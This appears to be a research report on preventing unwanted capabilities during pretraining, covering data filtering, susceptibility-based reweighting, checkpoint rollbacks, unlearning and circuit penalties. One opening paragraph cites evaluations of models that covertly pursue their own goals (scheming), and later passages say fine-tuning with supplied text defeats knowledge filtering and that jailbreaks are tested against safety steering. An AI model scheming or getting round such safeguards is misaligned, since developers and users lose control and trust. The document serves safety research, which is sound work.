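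Some evidence suggests that precursors chosen without a known mechanism are poor predictors of more worrying capabilities. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* examined behavioral tests of simpler abilities thought to precede scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Their power to predict results on the full scheming evaluations ranged from low to medium. Easy versions were somewhat useful, while hard versions were uninformative or misleading. The set of tests was small and measured behavior instead of circuits, but Apollo Research considers this reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

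Howe names the lack of known precursors as the first obstacle to using the method on frontier models, and the lack of negative runs as the second. A developer normally trains one model at full size, with no blocked copy to compare it with. Howe proposes building a library of blocked runs, including traps, by removing the data or the part of the architecture that the capability needs. Only small ones would be affordable, and their main use might be to rule out bad alarms. An alarm that fails on them is a poor candidate for a large model, but one that passes would still need its timing and false-alarm rate measured again at the larger scale.

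## Changing the training data

When monitoring flags a possible unwanted capability or circuit, the most direct response is to change the training data for the rest of the run. This doesn't change the architecture, and developers already adjust the data mixture between stages of training. However, it is hard to find the text responsible before the model has learned too much from it.

### Options after an alarm

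Most of the options amount to giving each token a weight m in the training loss:

L = (1/T) Σ mₜ ℓₜ

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary loss on token t. In normal training every weight is 1. A weight of 0.5 halves a token's effect on the update, a weight of 2 is roughly like showing the token twice, and a weight of 0 means the model no longer learns to predict that token.

A developer can filter training data by removing whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents would also discard a lot of non-medical text. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document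 filter strict enough to catch every such token would discard most of the corpus.

Token filtering comes in two forms. Loss masking gives the medical tokens a weight of 0 in the loss but leaves them in the text, so the model still uses them as context for later words. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides it from the model but leaves gaps in the sentences.

A developer can also add text to counterbalance the harmful text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain why the behavior was unsafe, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also put a tag in harmful passages so that the model would learn to recognize them. Counterbalancing is better suited to dispositions than to hazardous knowledge, because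 a model that reads both a dangerous protocol and a warning about it can learn both.

### Finding the responsible data

The usual tool is a classifier that recognizes text about the unwanted subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage classifier for biological-weapons knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, listed technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and a simple search flagged documents that contained at least two of them. The search cleared more than 91 percent of pretraining documents. A small language model, fine-tuned to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology, then checked the rest.

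Building and running this filter added 0.83 percent to the compute used for training. Running it took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU per hour. A developer could prepare a filter like this before the run and apply it to the remaining text after an alarm.

Classifying tokens requires finer labels. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, picking out 600 features whose descriptions related to medicine. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated one. Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the labels. It read the text in both directions, since whether "virus" is a medical word depends on what comes before and after it.

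A classifier finds text about a subject, but the model may also learn the capability from other text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages contain no obvious medical knowledge and would get past their filter. The problem is probably worse for a capability such as deception, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a chosen test example would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. A developer could use them to rank training passages, whatever their topic, by how much they improve the model's answers about pathogens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses singular learning theory to argue that an example's influence rises and falls during training and peaks at phase transitions, although researchers usually treat it as fixed. If so, a ranking based on a finished model could miss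 the examples that mattered most while a capability was forming, and a developer would do better to calculate influence at checkpoints close to the alarm. Like other predictions from that theory, this one needs testing on each kind of network.

Susceptibilities measure how data affects a model's internal structure rather than its outputs. The most explicit method for working out how to change the data is based on them.

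### Patterning

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a desired change inside the model and calculate the change in training data that should produce it. They call this the dual of interpretability, which starts from a trained model and tries to explain its internal structure.

Let μ be a measurement of the model's internals. In the language-model experiments, μ is the average rise in loss when one attention head's weights vary slightly and all other weights stay fixed. The weights are sampled in the same way as for the local learning coefficient (LLC). Let h be how much a certain pattern counts in the training data. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which μ changes as h changes, apart from a constant factor.

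Wang and Murfet can estimate χ for a single token without retraining the model. They vary the head's weights many times, and each time record the overall loss and the loss on that token. Then

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance. The larger this is in either direction, the more the head should respond if the token counts for more in training.

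With several internal measurements and several data patterns, χ becomes a matrix, and a small shift in the data produces the change

dμ = χ dh

To find the data shift for a target change, they invert the relation:

dh = χ† dμ_target

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when the numbers of patterns and measurements differ. It gives the smallest data shift that would achieve the target.

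The matrix also splits into modes, each of which pairs one pattern in the data with one structure in the model. Within a single mode, the inversion is ordinary division. If the coupling between pattern and structure is 0.5 and the developer wants to change the structure by −0.1, the required shift is

dh = −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2

so the pattern should count for 0.2 less. With a coupling of only 0.05, the shift would have to be −2, which is impossible for a pattern that starts with a weight of 1. If the coupling is zero, no reweighting of that pattern can change the structure.

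The matrix becomes more useful when an unwanted circuit shares data with a useful one. Suppose the first of two patterns affects the unwanted circuit with a strength of 0.5 and the useful one with a strength of 0.3, while the second affects them with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4. Reducing only the first pattern by 0.2 would change the unwanted circuit by −0.1 and the useful one by −0.06. Solving for both circuits together gives a shift of about −0.29 in the first pattern and +0.21 in the second, which has the same effect on the unwanted circuit and leaves the useful one unchanged.

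All of this holds only for small shifts, because χ changes as the model and its data change. Wang and Murfet's experiments used large shifts, including removing a pattern entirely.

### Preventing an induction circuit

Their main experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token in a sample of the training text. Tokens that continued a repeated sequence and the heads of the induction circuit both stood out in the second-largest component of these measurements. Each token's score on this component determined its weight in the loss. The tokens most strongly associated with repetition got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, those less strongly associated got a weight between that value and 1, and the rest kept a weight of 1.

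Wang and Murfet trained four new models at each setting:

| Weight on repetition tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | Also earlier and stronger, often three |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Removing the chosen tokens and amplifying them both had the predicted effect, which is good evidence that these tokens drive the circuit.

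The suppression had side effects. Models trained with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text, which is expected because repetition is so common. Their heads also responded somewhat differently to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. A developer who suppressed a circuit as widely useful as induction would have to accept a worse model.

A simpler method might have worked as well here. Howe's blocked runs prevented copying by using a language without repetition, which required no susceptibilities. Susceptibilities would help more with a structure whose training data nobody can describe. But Wang and Murfet could link this component to the induction circuit only because earlier work had identified the circuit's heads.

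Measuring enough tokens for the experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. The measured tokens were enough for only about 4,000 training steps, so the new models trained on the same text several times. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows with roughly the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint grows in proportion to size. They also suggest training a separate model to predict the susceptibilities. For now, the method still takes too much compute to use in a large run.

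For a developer responding to an alarm, the most important detail is that the new weights applied from the first step of training and the susceptibilities came from a fully trained model. The experiment shows that a second run can avoid a structure found in the first. It does not test whether a weight of 0 would stop a circuit that had begun to form, or dismantle one that already existed. Wang and Murfet plan to develop a version that adjusts the data during training.

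### Choosing between two rules

Their other main experiment tried to control which of two rules a model learned. Small transformers had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested, like "(()())", or not. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A model could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings served as the test. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores near 0.

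According to singular learning theory, when two solutions fit the data equally well, an idealized learner favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 examples and compared the three models that scored highest on the test with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of example stood out, which they called "almost nested" and "almost equal" strings. Almost nested strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and Wang and Murfet expected them to make the nesting rule more complex. Almost equal strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, usually in an order that breaks the nesting early, and they expected these to make the counting rule more complex.

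They replaced part of the training set with generated strings of one kind or the other, and trained 100 models on each version:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings in the training data, all 100 models learned to count, even though both rules give the same answer on every added string.

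The increase to 0.497 happened in an unintended way. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLC of both rules. They lowered it more for nesting, so the balance still shifted toward nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for the linear approximation. They attribute the weaker effect to "almost equal" strings already being fairly common in the original data, at about 3,700 in every 100,000 random samples, compared with about 500 for "almost nested" strings.

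The intervention was much less effective for a developer who wants the model to learn nesting than for one who wants to prevent it. Changing the data to suppress nesting eliminated the rule completely, while changing it to promote nesting only made the rule more common. A developer could not rely on the formula alone and would need to retrain and test the model to see the effect of a data change. These changes were also in place from the start of training.

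### What filtering achieves

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on much larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text about hazardous biology. Their strongest filter used only a list of terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a final stage that emphasized specialized text.

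The test for hazardous knowledge used questions from WMDP, a benchmark of harmless facts related to weapons. On multiple-choice questions that a model could not easily guess from the options alone, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 35.4 percent. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about the level of chance. The average score on general benchmarks fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent.

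The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

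Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a paper's abstract along with a question about it. A model with a search tool might therefore find what the developer had removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

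The benefit may be smaller with a different filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They report this as a 33 percent reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

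Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counted as harmful, was the most accurate on artificial test documents. Running it on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained without any filter. The team suspects that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer who chose a filter by its accuracy on test documents could therefore choose badly, and would find out only by training a model.

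Token filtering gives the largest reported effects. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, document filtering produced about a 30-fold slowdown, and token removal more than a 7,000-fold slowdown. The effect grew with model size. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their performance fell slightly in biology and did not clearly fall in other subjects.

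Token removal was also harder to reverse than unlearning. In the 1.8-billion-weight models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method. Models with token removal could still be trained to refuse medical questions. After this training, they refused them at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests.

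The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of them at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, especially in larger models, but this also reduced performance in other subjects. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous capability from the few passages that any filter misses.

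These successes all concern knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because models learn them from a small part of the corpus, but works less well for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without specialized knowledge. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behavior. If this explanation is correct, a developer should consider filtering when an alarm concerns knowledge of pathogens, but might prefer counterbalancing when it concerns a harmful disposition.

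### Starting partway through

An alarm can only come after some training has happened, so any filtering it triggers starts late. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of a late start in models of up to 521 million weights. They trained the models on ordinary text first and began loss masking at different points in the run. Waiting until 40 percent of the run was complete made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown. For example, if filtering from the start would have produced a 1,000-fold slowdown, the late start would produce about a 100-fold slowdown. Filtering only near the end was far less effective still.

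In the Olmo 3 run, the 40 percent mark would have come around day 18 of the initial 44 days. Filtering from that point would still have been worthwhile, but much of the benefit would have been lost, possibly because a model learns most about a subject from its first exposures. These results cover only loss on medical text, and they don't show how easily fine-tuning would restore the rest of the knowledge if filtering started late.

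For a capability that forms in a short transition, briefly changing the data at the right moment might have a large effect if influence peaks at transitions, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts. Wang and Murfet similarly suggest that it may eventually be enough to alter the data during short critical periods and use the original mixture for the rest of the run. Early warning would be more valuable if either suggestion is right, but the two experiments on patterning did not test them.

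For counterbalancing data, Sam and colleagues found that a delay can sometimes help. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and tags at different points. Before then, each model read only text that a filter had judged safe:

| Start of the safety data | Safe-only text beforehand | Average on seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|
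| From the beginning | None | 37.2% |
| After 20% | 120 billion tokens | 36.7% |
| After 60% | 360 billion tokens | 35.6% |
| Never | 600 billion tokens | 36.1% |

They measured safety by how often the models complied with harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models, immediately after pretraining and after instruction tuning. Training only on safe text gave the least safe model immediately after pretraining, which fits the idea that filtering alone is a poor way to control dispositions. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting after about 20 percent worked best.

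The best time to introduce the safety data changed when the tags were used to steer the model. The SafeBeam procedure generates several possible continuations and drops those for which the model gives a high probability to the harmful-content tag. It generally worked best when the tags had been present from the beginning, presumably because the model had longer to learn what they meant. Against jailbreaks optimized for each model, however, SafeBeam was more robust when the safety data started after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining.

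Models that started training on safety data later also received less of it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that quantity does not fully explain the differences. A more serious limitation for responding to an alarm is that the models had not been trained on any known harmful text before the switch. The results suggest that 20 percent of the way through a run is not too late to add counterbalancing data, but they do not show what happens when a model has already learned a harmful disposition.

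### When a data change backfires

Removing one piece of information from the training data can expose another. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied whether language models would reproduce email addresses from their training data. When the researchers removed certain addresses and retrained the model, it could reproduce other addresses that had seemed safe. Adding personal information also made existing information easier to extract. A developer who removes only the passages a model has memorized might therefore find that the retrained model has memorized others.

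In the same work, some addresses could not be extracted at one checkpoint but could be later, after the model had trained on similar-looking examples. The researchers call this assisted memorization. Because of it, information that can't be extracted at one checkpoint may become extractable as training continues, even if the model never sees the sensitive passage again.

Adding false information to the training data has not worked well as a way to suppress knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology to contain errors, then mixed these into the final stage of training. They hoped that learning false facts would make the true ones harder to learn. Instead, the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better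 on multiple-choice tests. If so, the increase reflects better test-taking more than dangerous knowledge, but a developer who looked only at the score would think the intervention had made things worse.

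## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Changing the training data affects only what the model learns from then on. If a capability has begun to form, a developer can also return the run to a checkpoint from before that happened and continue under new conditions. Developers of large models already roll back runs, mostly because training has become unstable.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback restores the weights and usually the optimizer's state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (how steeply the loss changes with that weight) and one of their squares. It uses both to calculate how far to move the weight. To repeat the original run exactly, the developer also has to restore the learning-rate schedule, the random seeds and the run's position in the training data.

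In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded these details during short training runs and then replayed the runs from a checkpoint. In the largest test, the replay reproduced all 2.8 billion weights of a Pythia model, and its optimizer state, bit for bit. The record was less than 0.04 percent of the size of one checkpoint. Each test used a single GPU, so it is unclear whether a run on thousands of GPUs could be replayed as exactly.

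A rollback keeps the data and objective that produced the capability, so the run should produce it again if it resumes unchanged. Reshuffling the remaining data might not help, since all 30 of Howe's models learned to copy regardless of their random seed. A rollback therefore only gives developers time for another intervention, such as filtering the data or penalizing the circuit.

Developers can change the data and learning rate when they resume a run. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this with the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion weights. After 7.05 trillion tokens, nearly halfway through pretraining, they kept the model's weights, discarded the optimizer's state and switched to a new data mixture. They raised the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps and trained for another 8.05 trillion tokens. A developer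 returning to an older checkpoint with filtered data could follow the same procedure.

Discarding the optimizer's state would not remove a capability, because what the model has learned is in the weights and Adam's averages mostly reflect recent gradients. At the settings the team used in midtraining, a gradient from 100 steps ago counts for less than 1 percent as much as the current one.

### Restarts after loss spikes

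A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that Google saw roughly 20 of them while training PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model from 2022. The engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large 2022 model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

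More recent systems restart automatically. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a monitor for a 70-billion-weight model that ignored brief spikes, because restarts waste computation and most brief spikes correct themselves. It restarted the run only if the loss stayed above one threshold for a whole window of steps and also exceeded a higher one. The restart point was the last checkpoint before the spike:

restart step = ⌊spike step / I⌋ × I

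where I is the number of steps between checkpoints and the brackets mean rounding down. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a spike at step 1,130 would send the run back to step 1,000.

Developers vary widely in how often they need to roll back. The K2 Team rolled back the largest K2-Horizon model 40 times, not counting restarts from the latest checkpoint. The deepest of these discarded 4,217 steps, or about 0.14 trillion tokens. The team's 7-billion-parameter model once went back 22,124 steps, about 2 percent of its run. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in all of training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an alternative for the Ling models, in which the software skips the affected update, returns its data to later batches at random and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

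Skipping a few batches often fixes a spike, but not always. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, deliberately caused spikes in small models. Skipping the batches that triggered a fast spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that spikes recurred after simple rollbacks. DeepSeek's models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and this routing seemed to make the problem worse. When a spike occurred, the training software rolled back a short way and temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the subnetworks. A developer dealing with an unwanted capability would need a similar combination of a short rollback and a change in how the model trains.

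*K2-Horizon* describes a loss spike that returned when training resumed unchanged. Near step 199,555, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed ten times from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The software then restarted the run more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 worked.

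Even so, a loss spike is easier to deal with than an unwanted capability. The software measures the loss at every step, so a developer can learn of a spike within the hour and usually find out within a few hundred more steps whether the restart worked. A capability may form without visibly affecting the loss. During midtraining, the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, without a corresponding loss spike. A developer should also confirm an alarm before acting on it, because rolling back after that one score would have discarded sound training.

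### Choosing the restart point

Returning to the last checkpoint before the event, which is the rule for loss spikes, may not go back far enough for a capability. Just before the behavior appears, its precursor is already in place, so the new training conditions would have to stop the last step of its formation. Wang and Murfet applied their reweighting from the first step of training, so they did not test whether a data change can stop a half-formed circuit from finishing.

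Returning to a point before the precursor formed lets the new conditions act earlier but discards more training. This helps only if those conditions can keep the precursor from forming. A previous-token head has many uses in ordinary text, so a model would probably develop one again even if the developer had removed most of the repetition. It would then be better to keep the head and focus on whatever builds on it. Restarting earlier makes more sense when the precursor serves only the unwanted capability.

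The alarm is also a poor guide to when the precursor began, because it goes off only after a score passes a threshold. A developer should look back through the saved measurements for the last checkpoint at which the score was still near its starting level. The repeated spikes in the K2-Horizon run also suggest rolling back well before the first sign of a problem. A checkpoint about 40 steps before a spike was usually too late to restart from, but going back 3,500 steps was enough.

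Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case, which they call a time-bomb spike. A model trains normally for most of the run and then gets steadily worse without recovering. Rounding errors in its output layer grow rapidly before the loss rises, and computing that layer at higher precision kept the runs stable. A developer who rolled back to just before the loss rose and changed nothing else would presumably see the same failure.

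For hazardous knowledge, there may be no clean restart point. Abdullah X wanted to remove chosen examples completely, which means restarting before the model first saw any of them. If m examples lie at random positions in a run, the average share of the run that the developer must repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

If the relevant examples are spread randomly through the training data, rolling back to before the first one discards, on average, half the run when there is one example and 95 percent when there are 20. Ordinary web text probably contains many thousands of passages relevant to pathogens, so only a restart from near the beginning would avoid them all. A developer would have to accept that the model keeps some of this knowledge and return to the last checkpoint at which the test score was within the agreed range. Going back further would still help, since Rathi and Radford found that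 filtering works much better when it starts early.

An earlier restart also gives any added safety data longer to take effect. In experiments by Sam and colleagues, models that received such data earlier separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly in their final layer and refused fewer harmless requests. But those models had read only safe text before the data was added, so they are only roughly comparable to a model that has been rolled back.

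### What a rollback costs

As a hypothetical example, suppose an alarm goes off at 1.0 trillion tokens in a run of 10 trillion. If the ratio from Howe's small models held, the capability would emerge near 1.19 trillion. The developer continues training to 1.05 trillion while confirming the alarm, then returns to a checkpoint at 0.95 trillion, discarding 0.10 trillion tokens of training, or 1 percent of the budget.

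The table compares this with less favorable cases, using the speed and assumed GPU price of the Olmo 3 run:

| Case | Restart point (trillion tokens) | Training discarded (trillion tokens) | Share of budget | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm confirmed at 1.05 trillion | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1% | $36,000 |
| Same, with checkpoints 0.17 trillion apart | 0.84 | 0.21 | 2% | $75,000 |
| Same, but the precursor began to form just after 0.70 trillion | 0.70 | 0.35 | 3.5% | $124,000 |
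| Discovery at the end of the run | 0.95 | 9.05 | 90.5% | $3.2 million |

A larger model would need more compute per token, but the proportions would be the same. Early detection reduces the discarded training by a factor of about 90 in the best case and 26 if the developer has to go back to 0.70 trillion tokens. Rollbacks of 1 or 2 percent are also no larger than what the K2 Team accepted for stability.

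These figures assume that the intervention works the first time. To check, the developer has to train past the point where the capability would have emerged, which could be as late as 1.36 trillion tokens, the upper end of Howe's interval. If the capability appears anyway, returning to 0.95 trillion a second time could discard another 0.41 trillion tokens of training, which is about 4 percent of the budget and four times as much as the original rollback discarded.

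The spacing of 0.17 trillion tokens in the second row comes from K2-Horizon. The team saved the largest model about every 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, but deleted most of the older checkpoints to limit storage, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. The final weights alone take up 758 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A full checkpoint, with the weights and both of Adam's averages at 32 bits, would need about 4.5 terabytes, so keeping all 1,800 from the run would take about 8 petabytes.

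A developer who expects to roll back could keep every checkpoint from the most recent 0.2 trillion tokens and only widely spaced ones from earlier in the run. For a model of this size, that would add 24 checkpoints, or roughly 110 terabytes of storage. The recent checkpoints would allow the restart at 0.95 trillion tokens in the example, but not the one at 0.70 trillion.

Pausing training to investigate could cost more than the rollback itself. At the same price, leaving 1,024 GPUs idle for three days would cost $147,000, about four times as much as the training discarded in the best case. A developer that keeps training while it investigates loses those three days of training only if the alarm proves correct. Continuing is therefore usually cheaper, provided that the restart checkpoint is safe from deletion. The decision would still have to be quick in this example, because the run would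 go from 1.0 to 1.05 trillion tokens in about nine hours.

### Removing what a model learned with the help of old checkpoints

When a developer discovers the problem late, repeating most of the run may be too expensive. Some unlearning methods use an old checkpoint without retraining everything after it. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) starts from a checkpoint saved a fixed number of steps before the end of training. If none exists, the algorithm reconstructs one by mathematically undoing the last training steps. The procedure requires little computation when the number of steps is small, but then it rewinds only a short part of the run.

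Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, keep the finished model and use the old checkpoint to estimate what the unwanted documents did to it. They fine-tune a copy of a checkpoint from before the model saw those documents on the documents themselves. The resulting change in the weights is an estimate of the documents' effect, and they subtract it from the finished model:

θ_new = θ_final − α(θ_tuned − θ_checkpoint)

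θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α sets how much of the change to remove. The method can also add a similar term for text the model should retain. Unlike a rollback, this method keeps what the model learned after the checkpoint.

To test the method, Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on facts about 200 fictional authors and then tried to remove a tenth of the authors. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true one, to a false one or to the answer of a model that had never seen the removed authors. The table also includes NPO and RMU, two unlearning methods that don't use old checkpoints:

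| Method | True answer gone, removed authors | Matches the model that never saw them | Knowledge kept, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Checkpoint just before the documents | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU removed more of the targeted knowledge than the other methods did and also preserved more of the rest, but it often made the model refuse to answer, which could reveal what the developer had removed. That might not matter to a developer worried about pathogens. The old-checkpoint method is better suited to making a model behave as if it had never read certain documents.

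The method did especially well at undoing misinformation. Training OLMo 2 on false statements about well-known people and other entities lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 49.8 to 37.6 percent. Subtracting the estimated effect raised accuracy to 47.8 percent with the most recent checkpoint and 45.7 percent with the oldest. The best other method reached 40.3 percent.

In these tests, the model saw the unwanted documents at the end of its training. In a separate test, Rezaei and colleagues continued training a small Llama model on about 20 million tokens of web text after it had learned about the authors. The true answer was gone in 83 percent of cases with a checkpoint from before the model saw the authors, the same as for a model that had never seen them, and in 73 percent with a checkpoint from afterwards.

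Hazardous knowledge from a pretraining corpus is harder to remove by rolling back, because the relevant text is scattered through the run and any checkpoint that predates all of it would be very early. The developer would also need to know which documents taught the capability. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that developers keep an index of when a model encounters each piece of information, which would help them choose a checkpoint for unlearning or rollback.

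## Penalizing the circuit during training

A developer who has rolled back a run can also resume it with a penalty on the unwanted circuit. This is called targeted regularization, and it adds a term to the training loss:

L = L_text + λR

The training loss becomes L_text + λR, where L_text is the ordinary prediction loss, R is a score for the unwanted structure, such as how strongly attention heads attend to certain positions, and λ sets how much that score counts. Each training step moves the weights toward better predictions and a lower score. A negative λ would reward the structure. The score has to change smoothly with the weights so that the optimizer can compute which small adjustments would lower it. Attention weights change smoothly, but a count of heads above some threshold does not.

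### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues, who found that attention to grammatically related words spikes shortly before BERT's grammar improves, also trained BERT models with a penalty on that attention:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σ_{xⱼ ∈ D(xᵢ)} γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is BERT's loss for predicting hidden words, and D(xᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word xᵢ. The score γ is the strongest attention between the two words by any head in any layer, added over both directions. For example, in "The old dog chased a cat", the penalty rises if any head strongly connects "old" with "dog". An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations for the Wikipedia text. The value of λ used to suppress the structure was 0.001.

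The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. After fine-tuning each model, the researchers tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

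Suppression throughout training lowered the grammar score and made the model worse in general, but the model lost only about 30 percent of its grammar advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 0.62 on grammar, compared with 0.75 for normal ones. Their GLUE score had almost caught up, at 0.73 compared with 0.74. The suppressed models had apparently found other ways to do most of the GLUE tasks, but not to judge grammar.

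Suppressing the grammatical structure for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, but by 300,000 steps these models and normal ones had the same loss, 1.55. The briefly suppressed models also formed the structure sooner than normal ones, and its spike was larger. A developer who penalized an unwanted circuit only briefly could therefore end up with a stronger version of it.

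### The strategy that took its place

When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention, the loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, long before the usual drop at 20,000. The models instead became better at predicting hidden words from long stretches of context, and their attention to a word depended less on how close it was. The researchers conclude that these models relied more on the meaning of words across a passage than on local grammar.

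They also argue that the two strategies compete, since the alternative appeared earlier and more strongly when the grammatical one was unavailable. Penalizing one structure can therefore promote another. In BERT, the replacement was harmless, though worse at grammar. A developer who penalized an unwanted capability would not know in advance what would replace it, and might have no way to measure the replacement.

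### When the penalty starts and stops

Chen and colleagues also varied the step at which the penalty ended. The model still developed grammatical attention if the penalty ended well before the alternative strategy appeared, but the usual spike in that attention never came if the penalty ended long afterwards. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended during the transition to the alternative strategy.

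A developer would want lasting suppression, because the penalty could then end without the circuit returning. But the damage from changing the penalty during a transition matters, because an early-warning alarm is most likely to go off shortly before a transition or during one. The experiment doesn't directly test how a developer would respond to an alarm. The researchers removed a penalty while a replacement strategy was forming, whereas the developer would introduce one while the unwanted circuit was forming. All the penalties in the study began at the first step. Until someone tests a late start, it seems safer to return to a checkpoint from before the transition and apply the penalty from there.

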